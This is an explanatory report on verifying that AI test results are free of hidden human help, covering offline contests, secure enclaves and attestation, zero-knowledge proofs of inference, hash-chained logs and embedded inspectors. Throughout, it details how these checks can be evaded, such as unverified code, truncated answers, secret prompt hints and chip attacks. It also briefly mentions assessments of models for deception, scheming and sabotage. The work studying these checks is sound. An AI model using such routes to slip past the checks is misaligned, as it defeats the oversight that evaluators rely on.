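Some contests prevent intervention during the test by cutting the system off from its makers. The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize rewards openly shared models for solving competition problems. Entrants upload their code and model weights to Kaggle, a website for data science contests, which runs each entry without an internet connection on problems the entrant has never seen. The ARC Prize contest, which tests reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles and games, works the same way.

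In such a contest, an entrant's staff can't read the questions, change an answer, send a hint or switch to a better model for the test. They have to do all their work on the entry before the run begins. ARC Prize describes one notebook in the 2026 ARC contest, from a team called Tufa Labs, that turns the state of a game into variables that a model can examine with code. Every entrant is free to do this kind of human work on a harness.

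People can still choose which of their entries to put forward. If a team submits 30 versions and keeps the one with the best provisional score, that score will partly reflect luck. Contests limit this effect by using a separate set of hidden problems for the final ranking, since a version that was lucky on the first set will probably not be lucky again. Entrants also have to trust whoever holds the problems and runs the machines. Kaggle belongs to Google, so an evaluator testing a Google model this way might prefer another host.

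#### The weaker test for commercial models

ARC Prize also tests commercial models, but it can't do so offline because the puzzles have to pass through the companies' APIs. It therefore divides its unpublished puzzles into two sets. The contest uses a fully private set, which only a few trusted people can see, and commercial models get a "semi-private" set. ARC Prize requires zero data retention from these companies but accepts that some puzzles may leak over time, and it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

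For an outside team's system to qualify on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, its scores on public and semi-private puzzles must be within three percentage points of each other. Comparing the scores can reveal a system that has learned particular puzzles, but it would not reveal a person who helped equally with both sets.

ARC Prize takes two precautions with outside teams' systems, and First Proof could copy both. It reads the code for calls to unknown services and rarely verifies a system that has to send data to an API it doesn't trust, so an entrant can't easily hide a person behind such an API. It also opens its own accounts with the companies that supply the models or computers, so the entrant doesn't control the keys. Neither precaution prevents intervention by a company such as OpenAI, whose API ARC Prize accepts.

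#### Why closed models stay online

To enter its best model in an offline contest, a company would have to give someone else a copy of the weights. Anyone who stole that copy could run the model for free and remove its safeguards. The largest models also need far more computing power than a contest normally provides, and they depend on the company's own software to run well. A smaller version would be easier to run on the contest's hardware, but its score would be weak evidence about the product that customers use.

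An evaluator could instead bring the questions to the company and run the test there, in a sealed room with no outside connection. The weights would stay where they were, but the company would still own the computers and would have installed the software, so the evaluator would need a way to check what was running on them. Secure enclaves are meant to provide that check.

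## Can secure hardware or cryptographic proof exclude people?

Secure hardware can exclude people while a test is running, if the whole AI system fits inside it and has no other connection to the outside. Cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced an answer, whatever computer it ran on. Neither method has yet been applied to the leading models. In 2026, evaluators used secure hardware to test one of Google's smaller models, and researchers produced proofs for large open models using dozens of times the normal amount of computation.

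### How attestation works

The operator of a computer can't read or alter what is inside a secure enclave on it. But an evaluator who sends secret questions to an enclave also needs to know what program will receive them. Attestation, a signed statement from the chip about the software inside, is meant to provide this information. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly the following procedure for testing a company's model.

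1. The company and the evaluator agree on a program that will load the model, ask it each question and return the answers. Both calculate the program's fingerprint (a hash), a number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character of the code.
2. The company starts an enclave and loads the program. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware upwards, the layer below records its fingerprint.
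3. The chip signs the complete record with a private key, which it derives from secrets that the manufacturer burned into it.
4. The evaluator uses the manufacturer's certificates to check that the signature came from a genuine chip, and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. The record also has to include a random number that the evaluator has just sent. Otherwise the company could present an old record and run something else.
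5. The record contains a public key that the enclave generated when it started. The evaluator encrypts the questions with this key, so only that enclave can read them. The answers come back encrypted too.

A company employee who copies the machine's main memory during the test will get only scrambled data, because the chip encrypts that memory with a temporary key that no software can read.

A fingerprint is useful only if the evaluator knows what code it belongs to. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from its published source and get the same file and fingerprint. This isn't possible for the lowest layers, such as the chip's firmware, which Intel and AMD keep secret. The evaluator has to trust those companies, but the firmware is identical for every customer, so it would be a poor way to target one evaluator. Trask and colleagues argue that the chip's manufacturer and the company running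 the computer would have to conspire to defeat an enclave, but they don't claim that enclaves remove all need for trust.

### What has to be inside

A valid attestation doesn't by itself exclude people. The program in the enclave could forward each question to a mathematician who types the answer. The chip would still sign that program's fingerprint, and the signature would pass every check. Somebody therefore has to read the code and confirm that it doesn't forward questions outside the enclave.

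Trask and colleagues point out that an administrator who could log in remotely might change the program after the chip had signed its fingerprint. The enclave's software therefore has to disable remote login, the keyboard and the screen, and the program must be able to communicate only with the intended recipients of the results. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, enclaves also disable debugging tools such as breakpoints, which pause a running program for inspection. This prevents staff from stopping the model halfway through a problem to add a hint.

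The enclave also has to contain the whole system. A commercial product may include a filter that screens answers, a second model that chooses between drafts, and a harness that calls tools. If any of these runs outside the enclave, staff can intervene there. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents, in which the provider can fabricate the results of tools that run on its own machines, even if the harness runs on the customer's device.

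Web search makes it especially hard to exclude people, because a research agent could send its search terms to a server where a specialist adds a hint to the results. An evaluator could avoid this by giving the agent an offline copy of the research literature, but an agent that normally searches the live web might then do worse than usual.

The company must also finalize the weights and any hidden instructions before the questions arrive. If the enclave records a fingerprint of them, the evaluator can check that they haven't changed between the first and second rounds. Patching the model between rounds would be difficult anyway if the questions never left the enclave in readable form.

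Whoever hosts the enclave can still interfere by switching it off. If the company hosted it and could see the results, it might stop a run that was going badly, blame a crash and ask for another. The evaluator can prevent this by being the only one to receive the results and by counting every time a run is started.

If these conditions are met, a person could answer for the model or steer it live only by attacking the hardware or using a hidden route that the code review missed. Staff also couldn't secretly choose the best of five answers. The program might choose automatically, but the evaluator would see that in the code.

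### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposed using enclaves for safety tests in which the company and the auditor don't trust each other. The enclave runs the company's model on the auditor's questions without revealing either side's material to the other. Attestation then links the result to the software that produced it. Users can also verify afterwards that they are using a compliant model. Without this check, a company could submit a cautious version of its model for the audit and sell a different one.

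Their prototype ran Llama-3.1, one of Meta's open models. It tested whether such an audit is technically feasible, but left open whether a company would trust an enclave with a valuable secret model. *Cove*, a later proposal, points out that existing enclave audit schemes each use a custom protocol, and that their designers have to re-establish the chain of trust for every new configuration.

The computing overhead of an enclave depends on what the auditor wants to do. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a chat system in an H100 enclave and reports that the protection added less than 1% to the waiting time with a 32-billion-parameter model and long inputs. For tools that study a model's internal workings, Pour Demain measured an overhead of 33% to 38%, according to Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services. Even the higher overhead would be well worth accepting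 for an important safety test.

### The Gemini pilot

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test of this kind on a commercial company's secret model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. OpenMined, another nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange.

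In a 2024 rehearsal, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used PySyft to run GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* notes that both the model and the data were public, so a failure of the protection would not have exposed either side's confidential information.

In the 2026 pilot, Google sent the model's weights into an enclave on a single machine with one Nvidia H100 processor in its own cloud. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, from a reserve held by MLCommons, an organisation that publishes AI benchmarks. The prompts covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff judge them. The Singapore institute used a separate set of secret prompts about content that would be harmful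 in Singapore.

Neither Google's announcement nor the technical report by Trask and colleagues gives a score. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of the protection at less than 5%, but they take this figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and give no measurement from the pilot. They say that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing.

#### Code that the evaluator may not read

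Companies often treat the code that runs a model as a trade secret, which makes it hard for evaluators to check for hidden ways to send data out. The procedure lets a company black out parts of the code, provided that a program confirms that those parts use only operations from an approved list. The list might include adding and multiplying large tables of numbers but exclude anything that sends data over a network.

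Limiting the code to arithmetic on local data is a good way to prevent people from answering live, because the code then can't send a question to a mathematician. It could still contain prepared answers, but the company would have to guess the questions in advance.

In the pilot, however, Google could not fully meet the rule. Gemini's code used some of Google's private components, and the team decided that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering, so part of the code was neither open to inspection nor limited to the approved list. The team told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement.

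#### What it suggests about hidden people

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot designed to keep the questions and the weights secret. It compares the problem to a student seeing an exam paper in advance. The paper doesn't claim that the pilot excluded hidden staff, but secrecy largely has that effect, because a person who can't read a question can't answer it, give the model a hint about it, or repair the model's answer before the next round.

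Google's staff could still have made changes that didn't depend on the questions, such as supplying a more cautious version of the model. Attestation of the software doesn't show that the weights Google loaded were those its customers use. An evaluator could test this by asking both the enclave and the public service harmless, non-secret questions and comparing the answers statistically.

How far the secrecy can be trusted depends partly on Google itself. Besides the code that nobody outside could inspect, Trask and colleagues admit to two other gaps:

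- Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system. Its source code is public and Google publishes the expected fingerprints, but each build also uses a private signing key. Somebody without the key can't reproduce the same file.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. The procedure was supposed to let each participant verify the report without relying on a central service.

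Google owned the model, operated the cloud, wrote some uninspected code and helped verify the setup, which is a serious weakness if the evaluator is worried about Google's staff. Still, the pilot gave much better protection than an ordinary API test, which would have given Google every question in readable form. To read AVERI's prompts, somebody would probably have had to hide a backdoor in the uninspected code or tamper with the attestation service before the test. There is no evidence that anyone did. Running the test in another company's cloud, with a verification service that Google doesn't control, would remove much of the remaining reliance on Google.

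### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof of inference (running a trained model) lets an evaluator check that a particular model produced an answer, without trusting the computer that ran it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from the evaluator's question. The evaluator can check the proof on an ordinary computer and learns nothing else about the weights.

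A checker can verify a huge calculation without repeating it, as a simple example shows. Most of a model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose a provider says that *A* times *B* equals *C*, and each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. Instead, the checker can choose a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes only about three million. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results will differ at least half the time. After 20 random columns, the chance of missing an error is less than one in a million. Proofs of inference use more elaborate checks of this kind, and can add random masks to hide the weights.

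South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth with the checker. They were concerned that the public usually has to take a developer's reported test results at face value. They proposed combining proofs of a model's answers to a whole dataset into a certificate that a model with fixed, private weights achieved the stated accuracy or fairness score.

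Such a proof would rule out live answering if it covered every word of an answer, as well as the instructions and random choices behind it. If an employee corrected even one word, the company couldn't prove that the committed model had produced the text. But the systems that can handle large models don't yet cover all of these at once.

### How large a model can be proved?

In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, which can prove that an answer came from Llama 4 Maverick. This open model has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for any one token, which makes the proof more manageable. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that the model produced each response.

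The table compares FlashProve with the earlier system zkLLM and with Sable, which also appeared in November. The zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the Sable figures come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026).

| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | Yes |
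| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

Proofs have quickly become much faster to produce. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of the same Llama model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, more than 5,000 times as long as FlashProve. FlashProve still needs 70 to 95 times as much processor time as running the model normally. The provider also has to prepare the commitment to the weights once for each model, which takes about 39 minutes, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Checking one proof takes about 17 seconds.

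This overhead would be acceptable for many tests. Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 short questions, each totaling 1,000 tokens with its answer. At FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens a second, one H100 could process all of them in about five hours.

#### What the proofs cover

FlashProve is less useful against hidden people than its speed figures suggest. Solberg explains that, by default, each proof checks only one token, the model's top choice for what follows a given text. A person could write 900 words, and the company could still validly prove which token the model would add next. Checking every token of a 500-token answer this way would apparently take 500 proofs, or about 78 minutes on one H100.

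FlashProve also has an optional setting that checks every token of a finished reply, but it doesn't require each token to be the model's top choice, so a small human correction might pass. The system also doesn't check the random choices that models normally make between likely words, and it accepts replies that somebody has cut short. In a safety test, an employee could therefore delete the dangerous second half of an answer without being detected.

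Solberg's description deserves some caution because Sable is a competing system, but Sable covers more of what an evaluator would need. Its proof includes every token of a reply, the decision to stop and the random choices. Those choices depend on a number the evaluator supplies, so the company can't generate 100 answers to the same prompt and prove only the best one.

However, Sable's proofs gradually reveal information about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so the system suits open models for now. But an evaluator with enough computing power can already check an open model for hidden intervention by rerunning it, so Sable is least useful for these models.

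#### The proved model is slightly different

FlashProve and Sable replace the original model with a version that calculates only in whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences between runs. These versions don't always produce the same words as the originals. On ordinary text, Sable's top prediction differed from the original Qwen model's at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's differed from its original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

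Such differences don't have to make the model much worse. Solberg tested whole-number versions of two other Qwen models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. But the whole-number version's score isn't strictly a score for the product customers use, unless the company serves that version to everyone.

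Song (2026) tries to avoid this problem in *FlashProve-Next* by leaving the commercial model unchanged. The system records the model's calculations and later proves that a random sample of them was correct, within normal rounding error. Song mainly aims to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model. Tolerating small deviations can make sense for that purpose, and with the default settings a company could replace almost half the words in an answer without the proof failing.

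This makes the system much less useful against hidden editing. The company could lower the tolerance to 10%, but it would have to prove 2,073 samples instead of 315, which is about 6.6 times as much work. Even then, correcting one sign in a 1,000-token solution changes perhaps 0.1% of the tokens, so that edit would still pass. Song lists small output changes among the things the system doesn't protect against.

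#### Hints in hidden instructions

Providers often add instructions that customers can't see. If staff could change these for each question, an employee might add "try to disprove it" to a hard mathematics problem. The model would still write the whole answer. The provider could prove that the model produced it from the question and the hidden instructions, but even a strict check of every token wouldn't reveal the hint.

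Song's design includes the hidden instructions in the published commitment, so the company has to choose them in advance, although it can keep their wording secret. An evaluator would also need to know that the same commitment applies to ordinary customers, because the company might otherwise prepare special instructions for the test.

#### Who checks the proof system?

An error in the proof system could let a false proof pass. FlashProve's developers reduced this risk by proving its main guarantees in Lean, but Pogorelec notes that they don't promise an exact match between the technical paper, the Lean version and the code that runs. Independent experts should check that the three match before anyone relies on the system for an important result.

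### Help before the test, and attacks on the chip

Neither an enclave nor a proof of inference shows how the company trained its model. Staff could have guessed what an evaluator would ask and written thousands of similar questions with good answers to train it on, or patched the model after reading the questions in the records of an earlier test. The model might then give their prepared answers even inside a perfectly secure enclave.

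Researchers have begun working on proofs of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports timings for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Such a proof might eventually show that a company trained a model on a particular dataset. Somebody would still have to search that dataset for the evaluator's questions, and the company might not want to allow that.

A company can also select which model to submit before the test. Meta tried at least 27 private variants in Arena's ranking before it released Llama 4, and could have put the highest-scoring one into an enclave. The evaluator would know that this model had produced its answers unaided, but not how many others Meta had rejected.

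Companies can also choose which results to publish. If a company runs 50 private tests and releases a proof for the best one, the proof will still be valid. To prevent this, the company and the evaluator have to agree before the test that the evaluator will report the result whatever it is.

Unlike cryptographic proofs, enclaves also depend on the security of the chip. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the protection Nvidia declares for the H100 doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. Someone who extracted a chip's secret keys could sign false reports about what software it was running. The risk is greater when the company under test owns the machines, because its engineers can handle them for as long as they like. Machines owned by someone with no interest in the result would be safer. Such an attack takes much more skill than editing an answer, though,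 and would be very hard to explain as an innocent mistake.

### How far away is a leading system?

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, at one byte each, so it would have to be spread over at least 13 H100s. Trask and colleagues say that the leading models are growing beyond trillions of parameters. They next want to extend their method to large groups of machines, where every machine would need its own attestation and all the connections between them would have to be encrypted.

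The choice of processor is another obstacle. Song writes that this kind of attestation works on certain graphics processors but not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A company that normally runs a model on those chips would have to move it to different hardware for the test, then show that the moved model behaved like the original.

The price of cryptographic proofs may be a smaller problem than it first appears. Running GPT-6 Astra on First Proof's ten problems cost only $36 in October. If proving the run cost 95 times as much as the run itself, the bill would be about $3,400, similar to what ProofCouncil's run cost in June. But FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens (about 750 words) at a time, too few for most of First Proof's solutions, let alone the reasoning behind them. Sable has handled 16,384 tokens, though with a much smaller model and without hiding the model's weights.

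Long runs are even harder to prove. One of OpenAI's agent systems worked for 88 hours on a single mathematics problem. If proving that run took 70 times as much computing as the run itself, the proof would occupy the same processors for more than eight months. OpenAI could shorten this by using more processors, but it would also have to prove that the agents passed messages correctly and that their tools returned genuine results.

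Enclaves are therefore closer to practical use. A company could probably use one fairly soon to test a moderately large model on a single machine with several processors, especially if it let the evaluator inspect all the code. Testing a research system with many agents, live web search and hundreds of processors this way is much further off. For now, evaluators of such systems have to rely largely on the company's records and whatever access it gives outsiders.

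## What can logs, observers and inspectors inside a company establish?

A company's internal records could show whether its staff changed an answer, if the records are complete and someone independent can examine them. Outsiders rarely have that access. A published log contains only what the company chose to publish, and a contest official usually sees only what the company's servers send. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside inspectors much closer access, but the purpose was to study other risks.

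### Transcripts and disclosure cards

Google DeepMind has proposed a standard way to disclose how much people contributed to an AI's mathematics. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, rate each result on two scales, which they compare to the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. The first scale measures the AI's autonomy: primarily human, human–AI collaboration or essentially autonomous. The second measures the importance of the mathematics, from level 0 (negligible novelty) to level 4 (landmark breakthrough).

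The researchers rate one paper, about constants called eigenweights, as essentially autonomous and as level 2, meaning publishable research. Google's agent Aletheia produced all the mathematics in it, but people wrote the final text because the researchers believe that only humans can take responsibility for a paper. "Autonomous" therefore describes the source of the ideas, and readers can't assume from it that the model wrote the text.

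They also proposed the human–AI interaction card, which lists in order what people typed and what the AI returned, with a link to the raw text. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) includes a card with four entries for the first round of First Proof.

| Who | What they contributed |
|---|---|
| Human | A prompt containing the problems, copied word for word from First Proof's file |
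| Aletheia | A response |
| Human | A prompt asking for a check of the solution and a properly written version |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | A response |

Google's staff fixed the second prompt in advance and never asked Aletheia to explain a step, even one they didn't understand. Feng and colleagues thought such a question might be acceptable if the full transcript was public and observers agreed that the question contained no mathematical ideas. But they pointed out that only an expert would know which step to ask about.

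The card leaves out one human choice, which the paper discloses. Google ran two versions of Aletheia on different base models, and its staff used their own expertise to pick a preferred solution to each problem. According to most of the experts who judged the solutions, one version solved four problems, the other solved five, and the preferred solutions covered six. Having two attempts to choose from therefore added one or two problems. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among attempts brings a "potentially huge performance advantage". Because the card omits this choice, it could have looked the same if the staff had picked from 100 attempts.

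A set of accurate cards can also give a false impression of how often a system succeeds. In December 2025, Google tried Aletheia on 700 open problems from a public list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Feng and colleagues report that it returned 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians could reach a verdict on 200 of them and found that 13 correctly answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. If Google had published only those 13, each with a card stating truthfully that nobody had helped, readers could not have known that Aletheia succeeded on only about 2% of the problems. Google also published the other numbers, so readers can work out the success rate.

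### Edited logs, timestamps and commitments

Someone who gave a model a hint can delete it from the transcript, and the rest may still read naturally. Comparing the transcript's token count with the computing bill offers a partial check. If a transcript contains 400,000 tokens but the bill is for 2 million, the company has to account for the other 1.6 million, which might be harmless drafts that the software discarded or four failed attempts. The comparison works only if the transcript and the bill come from separate systems, since otherwise the same person could edit both.

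Archives can also contain honest mistakes. Google sent First Proof the wrong file for one version's answer to the tenth problem. Its public collection of Aletheia's work has since grown and now includes two outputs that Aletheia did not produce, according to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026). Google labels them as such, but the survey cites a dated snapshot of the collection so that readers can find the version it used.

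A timestamp can rule out some explanations. Google emailed its solutions to First Proof's organisers at 11:07 p.m. on February 13, 52 minutes before the official solutions were due to appear online, and the lead organiser later confirmed that Google's solutions had existed before the deadline. Google therefore can't have copied the published answers. But the problems had been public for eight days, and the email doesn't show whether a mathematician helped during that time.

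A company can establish more by committing to its log during a run. Each time the log gains an entry, a program calculates a hash (the kind of fingerprint that enclaves use) from the new entry and the previous hash. The company sends the latest hash to the evaluator every few minutes and hands over the log at the end. If somebody has meanwhile deleted a hint from the third entry, the third hash and all later ones will no longer match. The hashes don't reveal the model's work, so the company can keep the log secret until the run is over.

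This prevents people from rewriting the log later, but they could still leave the hint out from the start. They could also run the model ten times and report only one run. To make that harder, the evaluator can require the company to register every run before it begins. If the company registers ten runs and reports one, the evaluator can ask about the other nine. An unregistered run would probably show up only in the company's own computing records.

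### Observers at programming contests

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives university teams five hours to write programs that solve hard problems. At its World Finals in Baku in September 2025, Google and OpenAI entered AI systems that worked on the same 12 problems as the students. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that Google's system ran remotely, started ten minutes after the students and solved ten problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12.

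The organisers could see what each system submitted and when. OpenAI's submissions went directly to the official judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. OpenAI said in a statement, which Willison reproduces, that its system's first answer was correct on 11 problems and that it solved the hardest on the ninth try. This record of submissions is better evidence than the finished scripts that AI companies gave the Mathematical Olympiad's graders, because a company can't hide a wrong answer after submitting it.

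The ICPC organisers could not see answers that a company rejected before submission. OpenAI said that two models wrote solutions and one of them chose which to submit. If an employee had chosen instead, the same programs could have reached the judge. The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and accepted, but Lin and Cheng write in Google's announcement that the ICPC's review did not extend to "validating our system, processes, or underlying model".

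The speed of Google's system provides some reassurance that no one helped it. It solved eight problems within 45 minutes, and took less than half an hour to solve one that no university team solved. In its announcement, Google thanked six competitive programming experts for their insights, and they might have been able to help. There is no sign that any of them intervened during the contest, but remote officials could not have noticed a short hint.

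The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, dealt with this problem more openly in 2025. One AI company competed on site and two online. According to the minutes of IOI (2025), staff could reasonably verify the on-site entry, which had no internet access, but online participation was "verified only by the honour system". The on-site company could announce that IOI staff had verified that there was "no meaningful human interaction", while the online companies had to say that nobody had verified or supervised this. OpenAI competed online and placed first among the AI systems, according to Swisher Post's *OpenAI scores gold in one of the world’s top programming competitions*.

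Cutting off the internet matters more than having an official in the room. An official sitting beside a laptop connected to a data centre can watch the person at the keyboard, but can't see anyone working at the other end of the connection. Afterwards the IOI's scientific committee recommended officially accepting only on-site results from AI systems, and wanted rules that left no chance of "uncontrolled human intervention". A company would then have to bring its whole system to the contest, which would probably exclude the largest models. IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026) record that its leaders had still not agreed to hold an AI contest that year.

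The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence kept its 2026 AI track remote but relied less on trust. Under the rules of IOAI (2026), people could start a run, watch its output and restart services if an API failed, but could not correct or improve an answer. Someone who saw a run going badly could still restart it and claim that the API had failed. IOAI's main safeguard was to give awards only to models that the public can use and whose results the jury could reproduce. It also ranked internal models, but they could not win awards.

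### Inspectors inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has gained steadily closer access to the companies that make them. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own risks, it relied partly on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also decided which private information METR could publish.

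Anthropic went further in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members now had access like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In one of its first reports under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish unwelcome conclusions, including that an earlier Anthropic report had understated the acceleration. But even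 this narrow power to redact meant that readers had to take METR's word for much of the reasoning.

OpenAI announced a similar scheme in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

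None of these organisations is publicly known to have checked for hidden human help, or to have been asked to. Their published work concerns what the models can do or might do. OpenAI says its outside tests of GPT-5 covered subjects including laboratory planning, cyberattacks and deception by the model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that looked for deception and sabotage by the model. An inspector could do this work well without finding out whether an engineer had opened an evaluator's questions. Even employee-like access may not reveal that, because a company may keep customers' requests from most of its own employees.

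### Four levels of assurance

An auditor's conclusions depend on how much the company has to reveal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of a company's safety and security claims. The lead author works at AVERI, which took part in the Gemini enclave pilot. The last column of the table applies the levels to hidden human help, which the paper does not discuss.

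| Level | Length | Access that matters most here | Could it reveal hidden human help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, written statements, a few interviews | Probably not |
| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of testing logs, computing records, interviews in several departments | Sometimes, especially if staff selected the best results |
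| 3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Probably, unless somebody falsified the records |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, hardware checks, unannounced visits, several separate teams | Very probably |

At the first level, auditors largely accept what the company tells them and, according to Brundage and colleagues, can't detect intentional concealment. At the second level, auditors rerun some of the company's own evaluations and can catch it reporting only favourable results. But they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the records they sample are typical of the rest.

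The third level is the first at which an auditor could insist on seeing the records of who sent each request, which machine answered it and which employees could open it. Auditors at the fourth level could also check that nobody had altered those records, and could offer rewards to whistleblowers. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought the third level was very difficult and the fourth infeasible, though both might be ready in 2027 if companies and others invested in them soon. METR's access at Anthropic seems to fall between the second and third levels, because it is close and continuing but the third level also calls for several accredited auditors.

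### The records for one test run

To find out what happened in a single test, an inspector needs deep access to only a few of the company's records. After outside investigators began examining cases of AI agents misbehaving, METR published a list of the questions they should answer and the access they might need. A similar list for investigating hidden human help could be short.

| Question | Records to examine | Warning sign |
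|---|---|---|
| Who could read the requests? | Permissions, and a log of everyone who opened a request or watched it live | An employee opened a test question before the answer went out |
| Who changed the system? | Version history of the weights, hidden instructions, filters and routing rules | A rule that applies only to the evaluator's account |
| Which processes produced the output? | Start and finish times of each program, with hashes of what it received and returned | A sentence in the answer that no program wrote |
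| Did anybody discard attempts? | Job queues, computing bills and a list of all runs | Five runs of a question that the evaluator sent once |

Suppose a question reaches the company at 2:03 p.m. The model finishes its answer at 2:22, the access log shows that an engineer opened the question at 2:25, and the answer isn't sent until 2:41. The engineer may have interfered with the answer or may have been fixing a stalled server. If the hash of the model's answer matches the hash of the text the evaluator received, the engineer did not edit it. The inspector would then check whether the model had produced other answers for the engineer to choose from. If the hashes differ, somebody has to explain which program or person changed the text.

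Records from separate systems are harder to fake than a single log because their times, hashes and computing bills have to agree. An administrator who controls all the systems might still manage it. Interviews can help in that case, and can also reveal what no log contains, such as a manager's spoken instruction to fix 30 particular answers before the next round.

The inspector has to arrive before the company deletes its records, which may happen within weeks. Zero data retention makes inspection harder because it also destroys evidence of what the company received and returned. The company can delete the text and still allow inspection if it keeps hashes of the text, along with the times and access logs. The evaluator still has the questions and answers, so the inspector can calculate their hashes and compare them with the company's.

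### Confidentiality, independence and cost

Companies have good reasons to limit this kind of access. The records of a busy service include other customers' private conversations, and hidden instructions and routing rules can be trade secrets. Thieves can also target the inspectors. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict nondisclosure agreement. This should work for a single test run, since the inspector can filter the records by account and time and doesn't need to take copies away.

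The inspector's published finding could also be very short. A statement that all ten answers came unchanged from the model and that no employee opened the questions would tell competitors almost nothing. Anthropic's argument for redacting METR's evidence about the pace of research would therefore hardly apply here. If a company insisted on removing such a statement, readers would have a reason to doubt the result.

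Independence is harder to secure, because an inspector who needs the company's permission to return next year has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that staff wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. At the third level, they want someone other than the company to fund the audit. The IOI's experience suggests why the source of funding matters. Its minutes record that AI companies were paying substantial sums in connection with their participation, and members complained that its leaders had not been open about the arrangement.

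Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Those costs may be reasonable for a safety test that decides whether a company can release a model, but they are too high for a benchmark like First Proof, where running a system costs far less. Inspecting one run should cost much less than a full audit, but nobody would pay for an inspection after every test.

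Random inspections would be cheaper and could still deter cheating. Suppose a company agrees to keep the necessary records for every outside test, and an inspector later examines a random 5% of the tests. A company that secretly helped its model in 20 tests would have about a 64% chance of having at least one of them inspected. One that helped only once would have a 95% chance of escaping inspection, so evaluators would need to always inspect the most important tests.
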